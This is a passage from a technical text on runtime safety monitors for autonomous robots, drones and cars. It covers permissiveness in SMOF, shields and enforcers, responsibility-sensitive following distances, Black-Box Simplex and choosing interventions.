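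Engineers then list the interventions available to the monitor. Each has an effect, which removes some of the possible next states, and may have preconditions. The brakes have the effect

$$\text{next}(v) \neq v + 1$$

meaning that the speed cannot rise to the next value. The precondition is that v was 0 one step earlier. The value 1 covers the whole margin, so a robot that has been in the margin for a while may already be just under the limit, where braking comes too late.

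A strategy assigns interventions to the warning states. For the speed rule, the only strategy that works is to brake as soon as v becomes 1. For larger problems, SMOF searches a tree of possible strategies and abandons any branch that cannot lead to an acceptable strategy. It tests candidates with the model checker NuSMV, a program that examines every sequence of states a model allows. The result is therefore a proof about the model, and it does not apply to the robot if the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones.

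### Two tests of permissiveness

A strategy has to be safe and permissive, and SMOF expresses both requirements in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about a system's possible futures. In this notation, A means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path", while G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". Safety is the requirement that no path ever reaches a catastrophic state:

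$$AG(\lnot\,\text{catastrophic})$$

Permissiveness comes in two strengths, and SMOF can apply either to every non-catastrophic state s:

$$\text{universal: } AG(EF(s)) \qquad\qquad \text{simple: } EF(s)$$

EF(s) means the robot can reach s from its starting state. AG(EF(s)) means it can reach s from every state it could enter. SMOF requires this universal form by default.

Another rule forbids the airport robot to enter a prohibited zone, and the only intervention available is a permanent emergency stop. The monitor observes whether the robot is moving and whether it is far from the zone, near it or inside it. The obvious strategy is to stop the robot when it comes near.

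This strategy passes the simple test because the robot, starting far from the zone, can reach all four non-catastrophic states: moving far from the zone, stationary far from it, moving near it, and stationary near it once the stop is triggered. The strategy fails the universal test because the robot cannot get back to the other states from the last one. The stop remains in force as long as the robot is near the zone, so the robot cannot drive away.

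SMOF therefore reports that no solution exists for the universal requirement, and it returns the full-stop strategy for the simple requirement. Somebody then has to move the robot to a permitted area and restart it, so the robot loses independence as well as freedom of action. Masson still finds this strategy reasonable, because a controller that has driven the robot to the edge of a prohibited zone is probably malfunctioning.

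Even the universal test establishes only that a way back exists. It doesn't establish that the main controller will find it or how long the return will take, so a strategy that sends a robot on a long detour after every intervention can pass.

### An arm on a moving platform

A factory robot from the German company Kuka shows how a safe strategy can fail the permissiveness test and then pass once engineers add an intervention. The robot, an arm on a mobile platform, carries objects in a space it shares with workers. One of its rules is that the arm must not be extended when the platform moves at or above a maximum speed. The monitor observes the speed (low, within the margin, or too high) and the arm (folded or extended). Of the six possible states, only "too high and extended" is catastrophic.

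Suppose first that the monitor can only brake. It can stop the speed from rising, but if the platform were ever above the limit with its arm folded, the monitor could not stop the arm from extending. A safe strategy therefore has to keep the platform below the limit at all times, so it brakes whenever the speed enters the margin, wherever the arm is. The robot can then never drive above the limit with its arm folded, although that state is harmless in itself. It cannot reach that state even from the start, so the strategy fails both the simple test and the universal one.

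The engineers then add a second intervention, "block the arm", which keeps a folded arm folded and can be used only when the arm is already folded. SMOF now finds exactly one strategy that is safe and universally permissive.

| State | Brakes only | Brakes and arm block |
|---|---|---|
| Low speed, arm folded | no intervention | no intervention |
| Low speed, arm extended | no intervention | no intervention |
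| Within the margin, arm folded | brake | block the arm |
| Within the margin, arm extended | brake | brake |
| Too high, arm folded | unreachable | block the arm |
| Too high, arm extended | unreachable | unreachable |

The two interventions depend on each other. Brakes are reliable only when the speed has just entered the margin. The block keeps a folded arm folded throughout the margin, so the robot can be in the margin with its arm extended only if it came from low speed with the arm already out. The brakes can then act as it enters the margin, while they are still reliable. The robot can still reach high speed from there by folding its arm first.

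The safety rule stayed the same, and the robot regained its speed because the monitor had a more precise way to enforce it. Another rule for the same robot forbids the gripper from tilting an open box so far that parts fall out. At first the monitor could only brake the arm's rotation. This did not prevent a gripper that was already tilted from picking up a box, so no safe strategy existed. One solution was to relax the rule so that it applied only outside the storage area, where parts would fall from a greater height. The other was to let the monitor lock the gripper open while it was tilted, which kept the original rule.

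Masson examines six rules from the two robots. Four of them had no acceptable strategy at first, and a new intervention solved three of those four. The exception was the prohibited zone, where only a full stop was available. Six rules are a small sample, but they suggest that engineers should look for a better intervention before they weaken a safety rule. A new intervention may require adding actuators or making existing ones more reliable, and somebody has to think of it. Masson has designed a procedure for finding interventions, which examines the transitions into catastrophic states and proposes interventions that would cut them. Engineers then discard those they cannot build.

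### A robot whose work is in the warning states

Most robots have no reason to be in a warning state, but the airport robot has to enter one to do its job. It carries its light sensor on an arm at the side of the platform and must pass the sensor 15 to 20 cm above each lamp, at up to 1.4 m/s. Under a rule against collisions, each lamp counts as an obstacle, so a robot measuring one is in a warning state, a single step from hitting it.

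The original robot had two laser scanners low on the platform, which detected obstacles but could not tell a lamp from a person. The only safe response was to let nothing near the sensor arm, which prevented the robot from measuring anything. Sterela added a third scanner on the arm. If a low scanner detects something that the higher one does not, the object is short enough to pass under the arm.

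Better observation was not enough, because the monitor could still intervene only by stopping the robot completely. A safe strategy existed, but it stopped the robot whenever anything came close, including a lamp. Masson's diagnosis tool, which lists the states that a strategy makes unreachable, showed that the robot could never move with a lamp under its arm, which it had to do for its job.

After several rounds of discussion with Sterela's engineers, Masson added an intervention that prevents the robot from steering right, towards the lamps. The robot can then drive along the row but cannot get closer to it. This works only for stationary obstacles, so the model assumes that all low obstacles are stationary. The resulting strategy brings the robot to a full stop when a tall obstacle is close and restricts the steering when a low one is beside or under the arm. This intervention is part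 of the robot's normal work, because the steering is restricted the whole time the robot is measuring.

SMOF found this strategy by itself in a simplified model with 16 warning states and a single obstacle, represented as a point. A real runway can have several obstacles at once, some of them large, so Masson built a second model with five zones around the robot, each either empty or occupied. This model had 94 warning states, and the thorough version of the search could not finish in a realistic time. A faster version finished in four minutes but found no strategy, because it discards too many candidates when interventions have preconditions about the previous state.

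Masson therefore wrote the strategy by hand, guided by the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive. Checking one strategy is far easier than searching through all of them, so an engineer with a good idea can handle larger models than the automatic search can. But 94 warning states is not many for a robot in a busy place, and these came from only one of the robot's rules.

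### Protecting only the states that the task needs

Universal permissiveness requires every non-catastrophic state to remain reachable, even those a robot may never need, such as speeds just under a simple speed limit. Requiring only the safe states to remain reachable would give up the warning states, including those in which the airport robot measures lamps. Which states matter depends on the job, so no general definition can specify them.

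Masson's alternative is custom permissiveness. Engineers describe each function that the robot must keep as a set of states, and SMOF requires that at least one state in the set remain reachable from everywhere:

$$AG(EF(\text{function}))$$

The Kuka robot must be able to drive slowly or stop, drive at cruising speed, fold its arm and extend it. Its required cruising speed is below the safety margin, so it never needs to exceed the limit, even with the arm folded. With these four requirements, the brakes-only strategy, which SMOF had rejected, becomes acceptable. It may even be preferable, since the monitor never interferes with the arm. For a more detailed model of the gripper, SMOF found no permissive strategy under the general definition, but it found one when the only ability to preserve was carrying a box at a low tilt.

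If the search still fails, engineers can give up function in small steps. They can ask for less (moving slowly instead of at cruising speed), accept that one function may not come back after an intervention, or drop a function. For the prohibited zone, they would accept that the robot may be unable to move again after a full stop. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* (2018), which introduced the method, presents this as a way to reason about the trade-off between safety and availability. The method's main merit is probably that it records which functions the robot has lost, which can be hidden when engineers switch all states from universal to simple permissiveness at once.

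Custom permissiveness also has a risk. The safety rules may block states that nobody listed, so the monitor may stop a robot from doing a task it is given later. The engineers would then have to run the search again with the new function included.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a presentation from Amazon Robotics, includes lost function in its hazard analysis. It lists mission failure as a loss alongside injury and damage, and one of its three hazards is a warehouse robot that is in a restricted zone or unable to move. Stopping for too long because the software misclassified an object, when no person is present, therefore counts as an unsafe action. Engineers who use such an analysis have to address permissiveness from the start.

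The presentation's numerical requirements are less strict about needless stops. When a robot detects a person within braking distance, it must issue a stop within 100 ms in 95% of cases. Of all interventions, at least 95% must be effective and fewer than 2% may create a new hazard. None of these figures limits how much of a working day a robot may spend stopped needlessly. The framework was still in development in March 2026, and Amazon had not yet scheduled its pilot with ten robots.

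### Rules that conflict

SMOF finds a strategy for each rule separately, which keeps the models small. But two strategies may then require opposite actions, such as braking for the vehicle ahead and speeding up for the one behind. Engineers therefore combine the models at the end and check them together.

The first task is to make shared measurements agree. The airport robot's speed rule divides speed into three ranges, while its collision rule only distinguishes moving from stationary. The combined model uses four ranges, each of which corresponds to one value in both. The engineers then list the pairs of interventions, i and j, that must never occur together, and the model checker tests each pair:

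$$AG(\lnot(i \land j))$$

The check also retests permissiveness, because an intervention that is harmless under one rule may block states that matter under another. The airport robot's four rules passed. The model checker easily finds obvious contradictions, such as raising and lowering the same variable, but engineers have to foresee subtler conflicts, just as they have to translate hazards into invariants.

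### Least restrictive supervisors, shields and transparency

Control theorists studied a similar problem long before SMOF. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham modelled a machine as a source of events. A supervisor can forbid some of these events, such as a motor starting, but not others, such as a part breaking. They looked for the least restrictive supervisor, which forbids only what it must to keep the machine within its specification.

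Such a supervisor exists, provided it can observe every event, because permissions can be combined. If two supervisors are safe, a third that permits whatever either of them would permit is safe too. Combining all the safe supervisors gives the one that permits the most. Ramadge and Wonham also wanted the machine to be able to complete its task from any state it could reach. In SMOF's notation, this requirement is AG(EF(task complete)), which is close to custom permissiveness.

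SMOF has no such single best answer, because its interventions are coarse. Of the Kuka robot's two acceptable strategies, one gives up high speed and the other gives up extending the arm within the margin. Neither leaves the robot more freedom in every respect, so somebody who knows the job has to choose.

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) measure restraint by how much the supervisor changes the system's outputs. Their shield is an automatically built component that reads a system's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only if it would break a rule. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. Always showing red to everyone would satisfy all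 three rules, but the shield must also leave correct outputs alone, which Bloem and colleagues call minimum interference.

The third rule makes this hard because it depends on the past. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly gives green to both roads. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which a correct controller would have done. It therefore keeps track of both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. After a violation, it may deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row. If a second violation occurs in that time, it enters a fail-safe mode, which still enforces the rules but no longer minimises its changes. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) gives engineers more control over deviation through a hard limit that the shield must never exceed and a soft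 one that the design process minimises.

Minimum interference and permissiveness are separate properties, and a safety rule can have one without the other. The full stop beside the prohibited zone intervenes only when it has to, but it strands the robot. The airport robot can still reach every state even though its steering restriction is active throughout its working hours. Engineers who count only interventions would prefer the full stop, which is the less permissive of the two rules.

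Researchers in run-time enforcement, a field that grew out of computer security, use "transparency" for a requirement much like minimum interference. An enforcer is transparent if it passes on unchanged every command that keeps the system within its rules. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) trace how enforcers gained more ways to make corrections. Schneider's early enforcers could only halt a program. Ligatti's could also suppress or insert actions, and later ones could delay actions until they were known to be safe. Halting and delaying are of little use for a moving car, which needs a command at every moment.

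Sarwar and colleagues present an enforcer for hybrid systems, in which continuous quantities such as distance change while the system switches between modes such as "accelerate" and "brake". Earlier enforcers that could edit commands instantly did so only at the ticks of a clock. This one also predicts what will happen between ticks and can insert a command there.

In the simulation, a car follows another at a distance that must stay above 10 m, and a faulty controller issues one command per second. Without the enforcer, the car gets too close. With it, the first command to accelerate is delayed from 1 s to 1.29 s. The enforcer then inserts a hold-speed command at 5.22 s, suppresses another acceleration at 9 s, and inserts a deceleration at 10.67 s. The gap is still about 56 m when the run ends at 15 s. An enforcer that could act only at clock ticks would have had to step in at 5 s instead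 of 5.22 s, or let the gap shrink past its threshold before the next tick. Finer timing therefore gives the main controller slightly more freedom. The computation averages 4.67 ms per command, which is fast enough for a one-second clock.

The example also shows that an enforcer can be transparent and still overcautious if its rules are too strict. When the enforcer held back the first acceleration, the car was 99 m behind the one in front and driving more slowly than it. Sarwar and colleagues give a formula for the highest safe speed at a given distance. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², it allows about 27 m/s at 99 m, and the car was doing 10 m/s, so the delay was a very short false alarm. The enforcer still counts as transparent because transparency protects only commands that comply with the written rules, and the detailed rules here forbid acceleration at gaps below 100 m, far more than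 the 10 m that safety requires.

Sarwar and colleagues also state that enforcement is possible only if every permitted state has at least one command that leads to another permitted state. Otherwise, the enforcer will eventually have no safe command to send. The predictions needed for enforcement can be computed only for some classes of hybrid system. In the simulation, the car in front keeps a constant 50 km/h, so the results do not cover hard braking by that car.

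All these methods aim to exclude forbidden states completely. In many real settings this is impossible, because almost any action carries a tiny chance of harm, and a shield that blocks every such action may block nearly everything. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) examine shields that tolerate a fixed probability of harm and prove that no such shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe plan.

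Their proof uses a small example. Suppose a robot enters the left or right corridor with equal chance, each corridor has a shortcut in which the robot is certain to crash, and its owner tolerates a crash probability of one half. A plan to take the shortcut in only one corridor, left or right, is acceptable, but a plan to take it in both always ends in a crash. The shield's decision depends only on which corridor the robot is in. If it permits both shortcuts, it permits the plan that always crashes, and if it blocks either one, it forbids an acceptable plan. Combining the permissions of two acceptable plans can therefore allow an unacceptable one, so Ramadge and Wonham's argument for a single least restrictive supervisor fails here.

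A designer can still build a shield that cannot allow any more plans without breaking the safety guarantee. There are usually many such shields, and each leaves the robot free to do different things. Heck and colleagues work toward them by building shields step by step from records of situations and actions. These shields are safe from the start and allow more as the record grows, but the record may have to be very large before a shield is useful.

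## Calculating the latest safe moment to intervene

In SMOF, engineers set the width of each safety margin. For a moving machine, they can calculate this width from its speed, brakes, reaction time and sensor accuracy to find the last moment when an intervention still works.

### Why "not yet in collision" is not "safe"

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) begins with the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. One of its examples is a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but the collision is inevitable because the car would need about 125 m to stop, even braking hard at 8 m/s².

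A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Mathematicians call this property forward invariance. If x(t) is the state at time t and C is the safe set, then

$$x(t_0) \in C \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

Whether a set has this property depends on the controller. If a car's controller never brakes, every state in which the car is moving towards the wall is unsafe, however far away the wall is. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the machine's actual brakes, steering and engine. If the machine is in a state outside the kernel, no command can prevent a violation.

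A supervisor with one fixed fallback manoeuvre usually keeps the system within a smaller set of states than the viability kernel. For example, a car's supervisor that can only brake must intervene while there is still room to stop, even if the car could get much closer and still swerve around the obstacle. Adding manoeuvres gives the main controller more freedom, because the supervisor can wait until the last available one is about to become impossible.

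### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose that a robot drives straight towards a wall at speed v and can brake at a constant rate a. It stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). Before the brakes act, it travels a further vτ, where τ is the reaction time for sensing, computing and applying the brakes. Its sensor may also overstate the distance to the wall by up to e. The robot can therefore carry on only while the measured distance d satisfies

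$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau + e$$

For a robot with v = 2 m/s, a = 1 m/s², τ = 0.1 s and e = 0.3 m, the limit is

$$\frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} + 2 \times 0.1 + 0.3 = 2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.5 \text{ m}$$

If the floor might be wet and the engineers can count on only 0.5 m/s² of braking, the first term doubles to 4 m and the robot has to act at 4.5 m.

The cautious assumption restricts the robot's freedom of action on every dry day. In a room 5 m across, the robot could drive at 2 m/s for the first 2.5 m under the optimistic assumption. Under the cautious one, it could drive at that speed for only 0.5 m, or slow to about 1.4 m/s and still wait until it was 2.5 m from the wall to brake. The optimistic assumption is worse when it is wrong. If the robot waits until 2.5 m to brake on a floor that allows a deceleration of only 0.5 m/s², it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s, even if its sensor is exact.

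The formula must also allow for the time between checks. A monitor that checks ten times a second might find the robot at 2.51 m and let it continue, but by the next check the robot is at 2.31 m, which is too close. Engineers can include the interval in τ or have the monitor test the robot's predicted position at the next check.

### A car behind another car

A wall stays where it is, but a car in front may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, address this with responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules developed at the company Mobileye. Under the rule for following another car, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

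$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\, b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\, b_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_accel is the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
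- b_rear is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply after that.
- b_front is the strongest braking that the front car might apply.
- The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming it is accelerating as hard as it can. The third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while stopping.

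Suppose that both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car responds in 0.5 s and may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s², the minimum gap is

$$10 + 0.25 + 36.75 - 25 = 22 \text{ m}$$

If it can count on only 3 m/s², the gap is

$$10 + 0.25 + 73.5 - 25 = 58.75 \text{ m}$$

With cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 2,700 cars an hour at the first gap and about 1,100 at the second. The other assumptions matter as much:

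| Assumption changed from the 22 m case | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 22 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 47 m |
| Rear car responds in 2 s | 67 m |
| Rear car responds in 3.5 s | 118 m |

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives 2 s as the common-sense value for human drivers, and the delay assumed earlier for an outside check was 3.5 s. A fast on-board check therefore gives a car more freedom of action as well as more independence.

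The following car can't measure how hard the front car can brake, so b_front has to be assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high value makes the rule almost never wrong but the driving extremely defensive. They want regulators to set the values so that every driver, human or robotic, knows what to expect of the others. Intel describes its values as suggestions open to discussion.

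When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_rear or harder. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety*, it brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped. A proof by induction shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. When the gap first falls to the minimum, the rear car has just enough room to respond and stop, so no collision happens before it restores the gap or stops. If it stops too close, it may not start again until the gap is safe. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next.

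The rear car can apply the rule to each car around it separately and obey the strictest result. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up for one behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such a requirement could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead, as happens in Masson's dense traffic.

Responsibility-sensitive safety guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision, provided that other cars behave within the assumed limits. It cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway may be unable to escape, and the only sure way to avoid being surrounded is not to drive. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, both have to brake. With the figures above and both braking at 6 m/s², they need 94 m between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) includes safety theorems for both situations.

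Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one, as the original proof assumes. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula then gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car stops in a much shorter distance. But during the half-second response time the front car is already slowing while the rear car speeds up, and the cars keep closing until their speeds match, so they must start about 1.9 m apart to avoid touching. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for this case, and *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* generalises the calculation to any way of controlling the rear car. If the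 real controller is too complex for the calculation, engineers can use a simpler function that bounds its behaviour from above.

### Storing the safe set or simulating the fallback

The stopping formula is short because only distance and speed matter for a robot facing a wall. Many more quantities matter for an aircraft or a walking robot, and its safe set may be too complex to write down. Hobbs and colleagues compare two kinds of monitor, explicit and implicit.

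An explicit monitor stores a safe set that engineers computed beforehand, usually as a function h that is zero or positive for safe states and negative for all others. At each step, the monitor predicts the state the main controller's command would lead to and calculates h for it. This takes little computing, but finding a suitable h is hard for a complex machine. The available methods often yield a set much smaller than the viability kernel, so the supervisor forbids many harmless states. If the machine or its surroundings change, engineers may have to recompute the set.

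An implicit monitor predicts the state after the proposed command, then simulates the fallback manoeuvre from there, rather than storing such a boundary. In the wall example, it simulates full braking and checks whether the robot stops in time. Aircraft ground-collision avoidance works the same way, with a simulated pull-up instead of braking.

A simulation cannot run forever, so it has to end in a backup set, a small group of states that engineers already know are safe indefinitely. For a ground robot, these might be states in which it is stopped in a permitted place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs something like a circle that it can keep flying, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. The safe set contains every state from which the fallback manoeuvre reaches the backup set without breaking a rule, so a small amount of work beforehand can protect a large region.

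Simulation is also easier to adapt when conditions change. If the floor gets wet, the monitor needs only a new braking value. But its predictions become less accurate further into the future, and it usually checks only selected moments, so it can miss a brief violation between them. Engineers can shorten the simulation by computing a larger backup set in advance. On the wall problem, Hobbs and colleagues found that stored and simulated safe sets let the machine use nearly the same region, so the choice between them matters mainly for more complex machines.

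### Black-Box Simplex

Simplex is an older design in which a monitor switches from an unverified main controller to a fallback controller. Engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe, which is difficult for a machine with complicated dynamics, so they tend to choose a simple fallback even if a learned one would find better ways out of danger.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for this proof. Their supervisor always holds a stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked and that keeps the machine safe indefinitely. At each step:

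1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and continues to safety.
3. The decision module, the only part of the supervisor that engineers have to trust, simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check runs out of time, the old plan remains.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the decision module deletes that command from it. If only one command is left, the machine repeats it.

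A robot driving towards a wall might propose another 0.1 s at full speed, followed by braking. If the simulation shows that it would stop in time, the robot drives on. Otherwise, it starts the braking that it planned and checked one step earlier.

The proof of safety is again an induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, such as standing still. At every later step the stored plan is either a new one that has passed the check or the rest of the old one, and the rest of a safe plan is safe too. The machine therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers produce nonsense.

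This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, about transparency. Under this theorem, the main controller stays in charge throughout if each of its commands leaves some safe way to continue, the fallback controller always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback controller therefore reduces the machine's freedom of action but not its safety, because the supervisor rejects a harmless command when the fallback controller fails to find an existing safe way to continue.

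The team tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots started on a circle, and each had to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot still arrived. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

The other test used a detailed model of F-16 aircraft flying across a circle at the same height. The main controller steered them straight at each other. The fallback controller used neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks approximate a much larger lookup table of turning advice and were designed for two aircraft. The results table compares the closest distances when the networks gave advice directly and when Black-Box Simplex checked their plans. The aircraft were required to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

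| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were both safe, but the aircraft flew much straighter under Black-Box Simplex, while the networks alone sent them on wide detours. With fifteen, the aircraft began circling as if on a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to. Changing the required distance meant changing one number in the decision module, whereas the original system would have needed new tables and retrained networks.

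In the fifteen-aircraft run, the aircraft at their closest were only half a foot beyond the required distance. The supervisor lets the main controller use all the room the rule allows, so the required distance must be large enough to cover errors in the model. The decision module also checked the plans of all the aircraft together. An aircraft without access to another's plans would have to allow for the most dangerous move the other could make.

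Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the aircraft had to choose a new action every two seconds. A single processor simulating all fifteen at that speed could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. Missing the deadline would not endanger anyone, because the aircraft would follow their stored plan. But the plan they start with is to fly in circles, so with a slow computer they could circle safely and never get across.

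### How uncertainty shrinks the safe set

A simulation predicts a single future, but a real machine has imperfect sensors, encounters gusts and bumps, and shares its space with people whose actions it cannot predict with certainty. To guarantee safety, a monitor has to account for every future that these uncertainties allow. The states that the machine could be in at a given time form its reachable set, and a plan is safe only if no state in that set breaks a rule. Greater uncertainty enlarges the reachable set, so fewer plans pass.

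Mehmood and colleagues calculated reachable sets for seven robots in about 2 ms. The sets grew with each step into the future, partly because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands and cannot correct for deviations as a live controller would.

Koopman and colleagues show how much planning for a single worst case can restrict a vehicle's freedom. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the rear one on ice and the front one on a good surface, they calculate a following distance of more than half a kilometre. No road user would tolerate such a gap on a dry summer day. Even this distance is not safe in every case, because a front car on an icy hill may slide backwards into the one behind.

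One proposal is to divide the operating conditions into many small domains, such as flat dry road or a hill with ice patches. Engineers prove a safe distance for each domain, and the car switches between domains as conditions change, so on dry road it needs only the dry-road distance. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right domain, and it can make that choice using evidence too weak for a proof. In near-freezing weather, the car could switch to the ice domain before a bridge without having seen any ice. If a ball rolls into the street, it could slow down in case a child follows. It can't assume that a child is about to run out from behind every parked vehicle, because it would then hardly move.

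This recovers freedom only if the car can tell the domains apart. It may have to test its brakes from time to time to know how well they work. The approach also lets a company start with a slow car, perhaps one limited to 20 km/h in most conditions, and add faster domains as engineers validate them.

Online reachability, in which the machine calculates its reachable set as it operates, can recover more autonomy. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan tested it on two small drones. Their backup controller keeps the drones about a metre apart both sideways and in height, but they had verified it only within a small region around this formation. Confining the drones to that region would have been safe but very restrictive.

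Their supervisor lets the drones leave the verified region as long as they can certainly get back. At each step, it calculates a box that contains every state the drones could reach under the backup controller, given any disturbance within set bounds. If the whole box fits inside the verified region at some moment within the next second, the drones are safe. When the main controller ordered both drones to the same point, the supervisor adjusted the commands so that the drones hovered on either side of that point. The calculation usually took 2.5 to 3 ms on the drones' own computers, well within the 10 ms between commands.

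The experiment's conditions were favourable. The drones moved only in a vertical plane, and room cameras measured their positions, so the supervisor relied on outside equipment for its most important information. The experiment also assumed tiny disturbances. The bound on sideways acceleration was 0.0000005 m/s², which a light draught would exceed. Larger bounds would make the box bigger and keep the drones closer to their formation. The method also has to examine every corner of the box, and the number of corners rises from 256 with the experiment's eight variables to 65,536 with sixteen.

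### Learning when to switch

Some dangers, such as a gust that carries a small drone out of its permitted airspace, have no useful worst case. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) used simulated flights to train a supervisor to decide when to intervene.

Their drone had six rotors and had to stay inside a box of airspace. The supervisor could intervene only by switching off the rotors and opening a parachute, which ended the mission. The team set the random winds so that without a supervisor the drone left the box on about a quarter of flights. During training, the supervisor received a penalty of 1 if the drone left the box and a smaller penalty, α, if it opened the parachute. Suppose the drone has one last chance to open the parachute, and doing so would certainly keep it inside. Opening it is then worthwhile if the chance of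 leaving otherwise exceeds α, which is 10% when α = 0.1. A higher α gives fewer false alarms but more flights that leave the box.

The team compared the learned rule with one that opens the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge. The fixed rule opens it at the same distance whether the drone is flying quickly towards the edge or slowly away from it. The learned rule also uses the drone's velocity and the wind. In the simulations, it consistently achieved a better balance between staying inside and keeping the parachute closed.

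Reinforcement learning normally tries random actions, but here that would have left the supervisor with almost no completed missions to learn from. A flight has hundreds or thousands of steps, and if the supervisor opened the parachute at random on 1% of them, fewer than one flight in a hundred would last 500 steps. The team therefore began training with records of flights under the fixed-distance rule.

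The rule is also simple. It multiplies each measurement by a learned weight and adds the results, so an engineer can inspect it far more easily than a neural network. But it comes with no guarantee, and the team tested it on only one short route. The fixed-distance rule was a weak baseline. A stopping-distance formula, which also accounts for speed, might have closed much of the gap without any learning.

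A learned rule makes most sense where engineers cannot put a firm limit on the disturbance, because they cannot guarantee safety there anyway. For the robot approaching the wall, they know the limits of the brakes and can calculate the last safe moment to intervene. If a learned rule let the robot go past 2.5 m because it usually stops in time, the robot would have a little more room to move, but engineers could no longer guarantee that it would stop before the wall.

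## Choosing the intervention and handing control back

The stopping formula gives the last moment at which an intervention still works. Engineers have to choose what the supervisor does at that moment and how the main controller gets control back. A poor choice can keep the machine from completing its task and sometimes injure somebody.

### From a warning to a full stop

| Intervention | What the main controller can still do | Main weakness |
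|---|---|---|
| Warn | Everything | Useless if nobody responds in time |
| Slow down | The same actions, more slowly | Only delays some hazards, such as a bowl heading for a hot plate |
| Block one action | Everything except that action | The task may need that action |
| Adjust the command | Most of what it wanted | Requires a good model of the machine |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Nothing until it regains control | The task waits |
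| Stop | Nothing | Some machines cannot stop safely, and some stops do harm |

The order is only a rough guide to severity. For the Kuka robot, blocking the arm was milder than braking, because the robot could keep its speed.

Some systems use several interventions in turn. Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit said "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student by radio three times to recover. The unconscious student could not respond to any of this. At about the time of the third call, the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above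 the ground. The main controller here was a person, but a warning is just as useless to software that has no response to it.

### The Simplex architecture

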